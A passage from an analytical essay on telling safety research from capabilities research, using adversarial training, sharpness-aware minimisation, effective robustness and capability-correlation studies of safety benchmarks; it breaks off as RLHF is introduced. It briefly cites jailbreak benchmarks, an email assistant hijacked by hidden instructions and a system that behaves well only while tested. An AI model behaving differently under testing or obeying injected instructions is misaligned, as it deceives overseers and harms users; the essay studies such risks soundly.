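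The weaker attacks may explain why AdvProp gained twice as much clean accuracy on this network, although other training settings differed too. Xie and colleagues' own comparisons show how much the strength of the attack can matter. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in the series, scored 77.3% with ordinary training. AdvProp raised this to 77.6% with the weakest attack they tried and lowered it to 77.1% with attacks of up to four brightness steps. On the large EfficientNet-B7 the order was reversed, and the stronger attacks gave slightly better accuracy. (For their main results they chose the best attack strength for each network by its score on the same images they then reported, which flatters the method a little.)

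The strict effect test would therefore classify AdvProp on EfficientNet-B0 as capabilities research at one setting and not at another. Xie and colleagues measured the method's effect on a particular network with a particular attack, though people usually talk as if a method had only one effect.

They also found that the gain did not always depend on the separate statistics. On ResNets, training on a mixture of clean and attacked images with ordinary batch normalisation always reduced clean accuracy, by 1.4 to 3.2 points, whereas using separate statistics increased it. But on EfficientNet-B7 the same training with ordinary batch normalisation reached 85.1%, only 0.1 points below AdvProp. Xie and colleagues thought this was because the network was strong and the attacks were fairly weak. Most of the improvement in their best-known comparison therefore came from a form of adversarial training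 that researchers had used as a defence for years, applied with milder attacks to a better network.

### Adversarial changes to the weights

Adversarial training changes the images. In the second pair of papers, the researchers changed the network's weights.

In April 2020, Wu, Wang and Xia (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Landscape for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed adversarial weight perturbation as an addition to adversarial training. They were worried about a form of overfitting. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network could be more than 50 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, while the same gap for clean images was about 10 points. They found that the gap was smaller when the loss landscape was flatter, meaning that small changes to the weights did not raise the loss much. So they looked for the small change to the weights that did the most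 damage, and trained the network to do well in spite of it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i}\;L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

As before, $\theta$ is the weights and $\delta_i$ is an attacker's change to image $x_i$. The new term, $v$, is a change to the weights that is the same for all images. Wu and colleagues limited the size of $v$ in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights, 0.5% in their main CIFAR-10 comparison. Using $v$ added only about 8% to the training time.

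Later in 2020, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed a very similar method for making ordinary classifiers more accurate on new images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;L(\theta+v,\;x_i,\;y_i)$$

The important difference is that sharpness-aware minimisation uses clean images. If the attacker in Wu and colleagues' formula cannot change the images, every $\delta_i$ is zero and the formula becomes Foret and colleagues', apart from details. Foret and colleagues limited the size of $v$ across the whole network to $\rho$, which they usually set at about 0.05, and included an ordinary penalty on large weights in the formula.

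In each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient at that point, then returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update them. Each step therefore requires two gradient computations instead of the usual one.

Foret and colleagues justified the method with a theorem about generalisation, which is how well a network does on images it has not seen. With high probability over the choice of training set, and under some technical conditions,

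$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{train}}(\theta+v)\;+\;h\!\left(\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

The loss on new images is at most the worst training loss near the chosen weights, plus a term $h$ that grows with the size of the weights. Wu and colleagues gave a similar theoretical argument for their method, except that they wanted to keep the loss on attacked images low.

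There is no sign that one team took the idea from the other. Foret and colleagues did not mention adversarial weight perturbation when they discussed related work. They said that a concurrent project, on how networks withstand corrupted weights, was perhaps the closest to theirs. They distinguished their work from it by saying that theirs started from generalisation, included large experiments and produced further findings about sharpness. So researchers themselves sometimes use aims to tell similar methods apart.

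### Clean and robust accuracy in the second pair

Wu and colleagues tested their method on three datasets of small images, with two kinds of limit on the attacker. One dataset, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. The arrows show the change from adding weight perturbation to ordinary adversarial training.

| Images and limit on the attack | Accuracy under attack (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
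|---|---|---|
| SVHN, each pixel limited | 53.4 → 59.1 | 92.2 → 93.9 |
| SVHN, total change limited | 66.9 → 72.6 | 93.7 → 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel limited | 52.8 → 55.4 | 85.6 → 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total change limited | 69.2 → 72.7 | 89.6 → 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel limited | 27.2 → 30.7 | 56.3 → 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, total change limited | 41.3 → 45.6 | 62.7 → 65.1 |

Accuracy under attack rose in all six cases, while clean accuracy rose in four and fell in two. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, where the networks lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 2.6 points under attack. Wu and colleagues accepted that trade-off because they were comparing the most robust saved version of each network, but a team interested in clean accuracy would have rejected it.

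In the four cases where clean accuracy rose, the gains are relative to networks that had already lost accuracy through adversarial training. An ordinary network of the same general design scores about 94.5% on CIFAR-10, well above the 90.2% in the table, so nobody who wanted a better classifier of clean photographs would have used the method. Under the strict effect test, the method counts as capabilities research in those four cases if it is compared with the previous defence, but not if it is compared with the best classifier people could already build. Hendrycks and Mazeika's diagram does not settle which comparison to use, because model A could be either.

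Foret and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation to reduce a ResNet-152's error on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%, more than twice AdvProp's improvement on the same network design. Part of that gain came from longer training. The method doubles the computation per pass through the data, but 100 passes with it still gave an error 1.1 points lower than 200 passes without it. On CIFAR-100, the method reduced a wide residual network's error from 16.1% to 12.8%.

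They also tested robustness to wrong labels in the training data. When they gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, an ordinarily trained network got 68.8% of the clean test images right, and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation got 93.4%. This improvement is useful to anyone with badly labelled data, but the test didn't measure whether the network can withstand an attacker.

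### Sharpness-aware minimisation as a defence

Nearly three years later, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported that Foret and colleagues' method, with no attacked images in training, made networks harder to fool and raised their accuracy on unaltered images. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing only small changes to each image.

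| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under small attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 31.7 |
| Sharpness-aware, $\rho=0.2$ | 95.5 | 48.1 |
| Sharpness-aware, $\rho=0.5$ | 94.5 | 58.4 |
| Adversarial training | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| Adversarial training with weight perturbation | 89.7 | 86.3 |

This is the closest example here to the imaginary pair of papers, because Foret and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the same method. Foret and colleagues presented it as a way to improve accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues recommended it as a light defence for people unwilling to lose any accuracy. Judged by stated aim, the unchanged algorithm was capabilities research in 2020 and safety research in 2023.

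The new aim changed the settings. Foret and colleagues chose $\rho$ by accuracy on clean images held back from training, and found that 0.05 was a good default. Zhang and colleagues tried values up to ten times as large, because larger values tended to make the networks more robust. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, the network with $\rho=0.2$ is like model C, since it was more accurate and harder to fool than a network trained in the ordinary way. The network with $\rho=0.5$ is like model B, since it was much harder to fool but no more accurate. A researcher can therefore move the same method from the disputed category to the one that everybody accepts as safety research by changing only $\rho$.

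Zhang and colleagues introduced the improvement in robustness with a comparison that overstates it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% is for a network trained with Adam, a common optimiser. A network trained with plain gradient descent, which is the fairer comparison, already got 11.4%.

The attacks were also weak. When Wei and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel of CIFAR-100 images by one brightness step, their best sharpness-aware network got 28.3% right. With two steps it got 6.5%, while a network trained adversarially for one-step changes still got 46.6%. Wu and colleagues had tested their defence with changes of up to eight steps. Sharpness-aware training also didn't help with every other kind of damage. On pictures corrupted by effects such as fog and snow, Zhang and colleagues measured 32.6% accuracy for one sharpness-aware network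 and 34.9% for an ordinary one, although some variants of the method did slightly better than ordinary training.

Both papers explain the gain with nearly the same artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues used, in which a classifier can rely on one sturdy feature (the bird's shape) or many fragile ones (its textures). Let $W$ be the weight on shape divided by the total weight on textures. For attacks smaller than $\eta$, adversarial training with changes of size $\epsilon$ multiplies $W$ by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. Sharpness-aware minimisation, with changes of size $\rho$ to the weights, multiplies it by roughly

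$$1+\tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2$$

Adversarial training doubles the reliance on shape when the attack size is half of $\eta$, while sharpness-aware minimisation with $\rho = 0.1$ increases it by less than 1%. The proof gives the correct direction for the effect, but an effect that small could hardly explain the jump in the CIFAR-10 table. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply directly to networks with many layers.

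Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to classify a paper permanently when it comes out. Foret and colleagues' method already made networks harder to fool in 2020, but nobody had measured this because the people using the method were interested in something else. An effect test run at the time would have recorded a large gain in capabilities and better tolerance of wrong labels, but not the improved resistance to attacks.

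### NEFTune

Language models provide a looser parallel. NEFTune, a method from 2023, adds random noise to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words or parts of words, while the model is fine-tuned to follow instructions. It raised the AlpacaEval score of LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, from 29.79% to 64.69%. Its developers took their rule for scaling the noise from research on adversarial training, although NEFTune's noise is random rather than adversarial.

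NEFTune's stated aim was better performance, so it clearly counts as capabilities research under the motivation test. The effect test is harder to apply because the gains were on AlpacaEval, where another language model chooses between two answers, and such judges tend to favour longer answers. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed roughly the same. Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following instructions, so by that list NEFTune could still be a gain in general capabilities. Someone who thinks of capabilities as knowledge and reasoning would say that the model became more pleasant to talk to but no more capable.

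### What the aims changed

The researchers' aims explain the settings and the missing numbers, and they probably also influenced who took up each method, though nobody seems to have counted. Zhang and colleagues list six modified versions of sharpness-aware minimisation meant to improve ordinary accuracy or reduce computation, along with uses in language models. They mention much less work that followed Wu and colleagues in flattening the loss landscape under attack, and that work stayed within adversarial training. Researchers are still working on the accuracy version, as *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) shows. A method presented as a way to improve any classifier has a larger audience than one presented as an improvement to a defence that many people don't use.

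The motivation test is still not a good way to classify the techniques themselves. Separate normalisation statistics kept helping against attacks after November 2019, even though Xie and Yuille had by then joined a project with a different purpose.

Supporters of the effect test can deal with the changing settings by asking what a method could do for someone who wanted capabilities, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika advise. By that standard, separate statistics had a capabilities externality from the beginning, even though Xie and Yuille treated the gain as no difference at all. But it is hard to decide how far a method can be changed before it becomes a different one. Adversarial weight perturbation roughly becomes sharpness-aware minimisation if one removes the attacks on the images. Wu and colleagues' defence had a large capabilities externality if that change counts as retuning the same method,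 but a much smaller one if it counts as inventing a new method, and the two formulas don't settle which description is right.

It may be more useful to ask whether the defence research led to the gain in accuracy. For separate statistics it plausibly did, since the same two people used the idea for accuracy within five months. There is little reason to think so for weight perturbation. Foret and colleagues started from a theorem about generalisation and older work on flat loss landscapes, and would probably have arrived at their method if Wu and colleagues had never published. A missing citation is only weak evidence of independence, because people absorb ideas without remembering where they met them. On this view, separate statistics had a spillover of somewhat under a percentage point on ImageNet, and weight perturbation had almost none, even though sharpness-aware minimisation was the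 larger advance.

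## How to measure whether a gain favours safety

Xie and colleagues found that AdvProp, which trains a network on clean and attacked images with separate normalisation statistics for each, raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy by 0.7 points. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, by 7.0 points and cut the corruption score on ImageNet-C by 6.5. Both robustness gains are about ten times the gain in clean accuracy, so AdvProp seems to favour safety.

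Gains on different tests can't be compared point for point. A network that gets slightly better at ordinary photographs may get much better at difficult ones, even without training aimed at them. Whether AdvProp favours safety depends on whether it brings more robustness than another method, such as building a larger network, would at the same clean accuracy.

### Controlled comparisons

The simplest measurement is to train the same network twice on the same data, once with the method and once without, and report both metrics each time. If nothing else differs, any change comes from the method or from random variation between training runs. Keeping everything else the same takes care, because a new method often comes with longer training or more computation, as AugMix and sharpness-aware minimisation did.

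The result also depends on what "without the method" means. Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7 in three ways:

| Training of EfficientNet-B7 | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Corruption score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial, with shared statistics | 85.1 | 40.4 | 56.0 |
| AdvProp | 85.2 | 44.7 | 52.9 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of separate statistics. Clean accuracy hardly changes, while ImageNet-A accuracy rises by 4.3 points and the corruption score falls by 3.1. These figures are enough to show that separate statistics favoured robustness on this network.

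Comparing AdvProp with ordinary training is harder, because all three numbers improve. The experiment shows that AdvProp caused the improvements, but not how much of the extra robustness would appear in any network with 85.2% clean accuracy.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. In their example, one classifier scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on unfamiliar ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better on unfamiliar images, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, so they would call the first more robust.

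*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* used 204 ImageNet classifiers to determine how much accuracy a classifier normally loses when the test images change. These included 78 "standard" classifiers, which were not designed for robustness. The paper plotted each standard classifier's accuracy on the usual test images against its accuracy on a changed set. For ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test, the points lay almost exactly on a line.

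Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be a classifier's accuracy on the usual images and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the changed ones. Let $\beta(x)$ be the height of the trend line at usual accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the distance above the line:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

An ordinary classifier scores about zero, however accurate it is. The score is close to a direct measure of differential progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what would have come from capabilities advancing as usual.

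Taori and colleagues fitted the line after converting each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain, and it gave the best straight-line fits.

A method can score well on effective robustness by making a classifier worse. On sets of nearly identical video frames, where a classifier has to get every frame right, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 points lower on these sets than the same network without adversarial training. They had lost so much accuracy on single frames that the line predicted a very low score for them. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is $\mathrm{acc}_2$ with the method minus $\mathrm{acc}_2$ without it, and they want a useful method to improve both.

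Most of the robustness methods tested gave little or no effective robustness on unaltered photographs and video. The main exception was training on far more data, which helped slightly and not every time. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to attacks. A method can therefore favour safety on one benchmark and have no effect on another.

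Researchers' aims also re-enter the measurement when somebody decides which classifiers are ordinary enough to define the trend line. Taori and colleagues classed AdvProp as a robustness method, although its developers wanted to improve accuracy, and classed RandAugment, which alters training pictures at random, as standard training.

### AdvProp and the trend line

Xie and colleagues' tables contain the data needed to draw a trend line for AdvProp, though their paper does not include one. EfficientNets run from B0 to B7, each larger than the last, so the plain versions show the effect of scaling alone. In each cell below, the first number is for the plain network and the second is for AdvProp at the attack strength that gave the best clean accuracy.

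| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 → 77.6 | 6.7 → 7.1 | 70.7 → 66.2 |
| B1 | 79.2 → 79.6 | 9.0 → 10.1 | 65.1 → 60.2 |
| B2 | 80.3 → 80.5 | 10.8 → 11.8 | 64.1 → 61.4 |
| B3 | 81.7 → 81.9 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 62.9 → 57.8 |
| B4 | 83.0 → 83.3 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 60.7 → 58.6 |
| B5 | 83.7 → 84.3 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 62.3 → 56.2 |
| B6 | 84.2 → 84.8 | 34.5 → 40.6 | 60.6 → 53.6 |
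| B7 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 37.7 → 44.7 | 59.4 → 52.9 |

For ImageNet-A, a straight line fitted to the logit-transformed accuracies of the eight plain networks gives $\beta(84.5)=36.4$ and $\beta(85.2)=42.5$. Scaling that added 0.7 points of clean accuracy would have added about 6.1 points on ImageNet-A, whereas AdvProp added 7.0. Effective robustness is $37.7-36.4=1.3$ points for plain B7 and $44.7-42.5=2.2$ points for AdvProp B7, so AdvProp contributed about 0.9 points.

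That is too small to distinguish from zero. The plain networks lie up to about 2 points off the curve, and a standard 95% prediction range for a plain network with 85.2% clean accuracy runs from about 35% to 50%. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend can raise or lower the estimate. A line through the raw percentages of the four largest networks predicts a gain of 5.3 points, and extrapolating from B6 and B7 alone predicts 7.5, which is more than AdvProp achieved.

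A straight line fitted to all eight raw percentages would have led to a different conclusion. It predicts a gain of only 3.1 points, so the other 3.9 would be attributed to AdvProp. But the relationship bends sharply upward, and the line is already off by almost 4 points for plain B7. Taori and colleagues found the same bend in their much larger collection. Networks worse than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, because it contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

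The corruption score, by contrast, would have fallen much less with scaling than it did with AdvProp. Among the plain networks, it falls by about 1.3 for each point of clean accuracy, so a 0.7-point gain from scaling would have lowered it by 0.9. AdvProp lowered it by 6.5, leaving 5.6 that clean accuracy doesn't explain. Even at the steeper rate between B6 and B7, the same gain would have lowered it by only 2.8. The 95% range for a plain network with 85.2% clean accuracy is about 55 to 62, and AdvProp's score of 52.9 is below it.

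Two rows of the table support both verdicts without any fitting. AdvProp B5 and plain B6 have nearly the same clean accuracy (84.3% and 84.2%) and nearly the same score on ImageNet-A (34.4% and 34.5%), but on corrupted pictures AdvProp B5 scores 56.2 and plain B6 scores 60.6.

So AdvProp favoured robustness to corruption, while its gain on ImageNet-A was about what a more accurate network would have had anyway. Both conclusions rest on a line fitted to eight related networks, and it has to extend past its last point because AdvProp B7 is slightly more accurate than any of them. Because of rounding, the gain of 0.7 could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, which moves the ImageNet-A prediction by almost a point either way. Xie and colleagues also shrank all corrupted pictures to one size, although large EfficientNets normally take larger pictures. That may have held back the big plain networks and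 made the corruption trend look flatter than it is.

Another problem is that the result depends on which networks count as ordinary. Taori and colleagues measured average accuracy on 38 kinds of corruption, and B7 scored 62.8% with its usual training, 68.9% with AdvProp and 69.1% with RandAugment. AdvProp did much better than expected from scaling, but no better than RandAugment, which they counted as standard training. On B5, AdvProp was still ahead of RandAugment, by 67.8% to 63.4%.

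They also tested whether AdvProp networks resist attacks, which Xie and colleagues had not done. B6's average accuracy under four weak attacks was 34.3% with its usual training and 50.7% with AdvProp. Going from B0 to B6 without AdvProp had raised the same average by less than 4 points. By this measure, a method published purely to raise accuracy was also a fairly good defence against weak attacks.

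### Capabilities correlation

A trend line requires a family of comparable models, and each benchmark needs a new line. Ren and colleagues asked more generally whether more capable models score higher on safety benchmarks anyway, and answered the question in three steps.

1. They put the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks into a table $B$, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
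2. They found the weights $w$ for which the weighted totals $s_i=\sum_j B_{ij}w_j$ differ most between models, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. These weights are the first principal component, and $s_i$ is model $i$'s capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties, the correlation is

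$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 100% when the two orders are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is $1-24/120$, or 80%.

As a guide to what counts as high, the capability benchmarks for chat models had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. These were their results for robustness, scored so that a higher number is safer, with ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score for vision models:

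| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Whether one statement follows from another, with examples people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse) built with gradients | −28.4% |
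| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Small, deliberately harmful changes to pictures | −41.8% |

The ImageNet-A figure fits the AdvProp calculation, in which clean accuracy explained nearly all of the gain. Comparing the AdvGLUE figure with the 61.7% correlation for the ordinary language tasks behind it shows that making the tasks adversarial hardly changed what they measured.

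The negative figures need more caution. With 26 chat models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of about 39% or more in size, and two of the three jailbreak results are smaller. The two vision results also come from different sets of models. Ren and colleagues tested 63 networks on ImageNet-A, ranging from small old ones to large transformers, but for gradient attacks they tested about the same number of adversarially trained networks, many of them copies of one design trained against attacks of different strengths. Adversarial training usually trades clean accuracy for robustness, which tends to produce a negative correlation among such networks, so the −41.8% is poor evidence about whether a more capable ordinary network is easier to fool.

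A correlation also ignores the size of the effect. Suppose the weakest of 26 models scores 50% on a safety test, the strongest scores 51%, and the rest fall neatly in between. The correlation is 100%, yet scaling has barely improved safety, and a method that adds 10 points has done something scaling did not. In a comment on *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a post about this work, one of Ren's co-authors largely accepted the point and agreed that the spread of scores across models matters too. The co-author explained that the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

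### The Brier score

Sometimes one metric mixes a safety property with a capability, and simple algebra can separate them. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. Lower scores are better.

Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its answer, and let $a(c)$ be the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Ren and colleagues split the score into two parts:

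$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The refinement term shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right, and does not measure how accurately the model expresses its uncertainty.

A model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is $0+0.7\times0.3=0.21$. A second model that is always 99% confident and is right 90% of the time is overconfident by 9 points, but its Brier score is $0.09^2+0.9\times0.1\approx0.098$, less than half the first model's. Ranking the models' calibration by Brier score would therefore wrongly favour the overconfident one.

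Real models show the same problem. The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5% across language models and 98.5% across vision models. When Ren and colleagues used only the square root of the score's calibration term, the correlations fell to 20.1% and 15.2%.

The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on one model whose accuracy doesn't change, because the refinement term then changes little. It is misleading for comparing different models. Ren and colleagues prefer metrics that exclude capability by design, since researchers tend to ignore instructions on how to use a metric properly.

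### Different models and different benchmarks

The language models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Two studies from 2026 repeated parts of it on newer models, but neither used exactly the same method.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that scores on capability benchmarks for supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as scores on benchmarks for the same ability. This gives some support to using a single capabilities score. But scores on safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated only weakly, so even if one bias benchmark has a low correlation with capabilities, another may not.

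Desai and colleagues also confirmed an earlier warning about BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups that is meant to detect bias. Ren and colleagues had found a capabilities correlation of −37.3% for the questions whose text leaves the answer open, and 76.8% for those whose text settles it, which mostly test reading. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model.

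*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the instability more clearly. The team tested AI agents released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning. One safety benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Success at recognising harmless records had a correlation of 85% with one of the capability tests among the first nine models, but only 16% among 20 models. When the team instead averaged success on harmless and dangerous records, the correlation among the 20 models was 71%. Someone could therefore call R-Judge a capabilities benchmark or a separate safety benchmark, depending on which score they used.

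Small samples can also show a strong trade-off that disappears in a larger sample. With seven models, the team found a correlation of −64% between recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

They found a correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability of 8% among 21 models and 34% among 41, whereas Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for all three kinds of jailbreak. Developers may have become better at protecting their most capable models, but the two studies also used different jailbreaks, models and capability tests, and the change from 8% to 34% could itself be chance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), however,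 describes preliminary evidence from several agent benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. The evidence so far is too mixed to assume that robustness to jailbreaks rises or falls with capability in general.

### Methods and benchmarks

A correlation across models, even a perfectly stable one, doesn't show the effect of a particular method. ImageNet-A has a correlation of 97.9%, yet AdvProp B7 beat the adversarially trained B7 on it by 4.3 points with only 0.1 points more clean accuracy. A reviewer who dismissed every ImageNet-A result because of the correlation would have missed this gain.

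The opposite mistake is to trust a method because its benchmark has a low correlation with capabilities. Robustness to gradient attacks has a negative correlation with clean accuracy (−41.8%), yet AdvProp raised both clean accuracy and resistance to weak attacks. A team that reported only the attack results and cited the negative correlation would have hidden a capabilities gain that the controlled comparison shows.

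A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything worth improving. Safety scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation close to zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's main metric is a poor measure, because it gives 0.69 to a program that labels every record "unsafe". Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

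A strongly negative correlation can mean only that weak models are harmless. Ren and colleagues included a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, scored so that knowing less counts as safer, and its correlations with capabilities ranged from −81% to −88%. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons. They add that safety also depends on who uses a system and where, which a score for the model alone leaves out.

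AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best of the 18 models Wang and colleagues tested, but it also recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. Some of its apparent safety may have been incompetence, and a method that made it more competent could lower its safety score without making it more willing to do harm.

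## Which effects count, and over what period

A capabilities score measures only what a model can do. A new defence can also change what companies sell, how much money they attract and what other researchers build. People who agree to classify research by its effects can still disagree about a paper because they count different effects or count them over different periods.

### General capabilities and product value

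Christiano and Hendrycks disagreed in this way about robustness. Hendrycks had written that most research on adversarial robustness has no capabilities externalities. Christiano objected that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so any research that makes practical systems more robust also makes products more valuable. He held this view even more strongly about honesty research, since confident false statements were a major obstacle to releasing AI products at a company like Google.

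Hendrycks answered that a more valuable system isn't necessarily more capable. He accepted that safety helps sell AI systems and that safer systems might spread sooner, but he thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He preferred to count only general capabilities, because they are measurable and a dominant factor in AI development. He also argued that counting every possible harm would make too much safety work look harmful, since even discussing extinction risk draws attention to AI and could attract investment, and critics can accuse almost any safety measure of creating a false sense of security.

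Suppose a company makes cameras that unlock office doors when they recognise an employee. The cameras recognise employees 98% of the time, but an attacker wearing specially printed glasses gets in 90% of the time, so banks won't buy the cameras. A new defence cuts the attacker's success rate to 5% and leaves the 98% unchanged. The new camera is like model B in Hendrycks and Mazeika's diagram, and the defence has no capabilities externality by Hendrycks's count, but it does by Christiano's, because banks start buying the cameras.

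How much that matters depends on what the company does with the money. A maker of door cameras will probably spend little of it on making AI more capable in general. But suppose a leading AI company has an assistant that reads customers' email, and strangers can hijack it by hiding instructions in a message. A defence that stopped this without making the assistant smarter might bring in billions, and the company would probably spend a good part of it training its next model. Hendrycks's assumption that the commercial effect is small seems reasonable for the cameras but doubtful for the assistant.

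Christiano did not want to condemn such defences. He complained that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and thought this vague definition was a particularly bad basis for a prohibition. Both men could approve of the camera defence, Hendrycks because he would not count the extra sales and Christiano because he would consider them a minor drawback.

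*When is AI safety research harmful* is more pessimistic about deployment, arguing that safety research gets AI systems to do what people want, which makes companies more likely to deploy them. If safety is really hard, the systems that people believe are safe at that point are likely to be unsafe. This requires a safety method that persuades buyers but doesn't work. A sceptical buyer can test a door camera by hiring somebody to attack it. The worry is more serious for a system that might behave well only while people are testing it.

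Safety research could also affect competition between companies. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post whose title uses slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that without regulation only cautious companies will adopt new safety methods, which will slow them down and let reckless companies pull ahead. By this argument, a defence that doubled the cost of training could do harm even if it left accuracy unchanged. The post concedes that businesses might prefer to buy from safer companies, and that its weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down. If Christiano is right about product value, a defence that customers will pay for need not hold a cautious company back.

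### Before, at and after publication

The effects of a piece of research also depend on when somebody asks about them:

1. Before the work starts, funders and researchers can only estimate its effects from the technique, earlier results and the team's aims.
2. At publication, readers can see the effects that the team measured.
3. Years later, other people may have used the work to build something that nobody expected.

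Before publication, Xie and Yuille's separate normalisation statistics looked like a defence. At publication, they still looked like a defence, with a negligible gain in clean accuracy. Five months later, they looked like a way to build better classifiers.

To judge whether safety research has sped up AI, we need to know what people built later, because someone may still find a capabilities gain where the original results table shows none.

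### Training on human feedback

The biggest dispute about later effects concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they judged best. He expected simple versions to have difficulties, for instance when people can't tell whether an action is good, and wanted a working version so that researchers could study these harder problems. Most machine learning researchers he talked to at the time thought training with expensive human judgements was impractical.

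OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:
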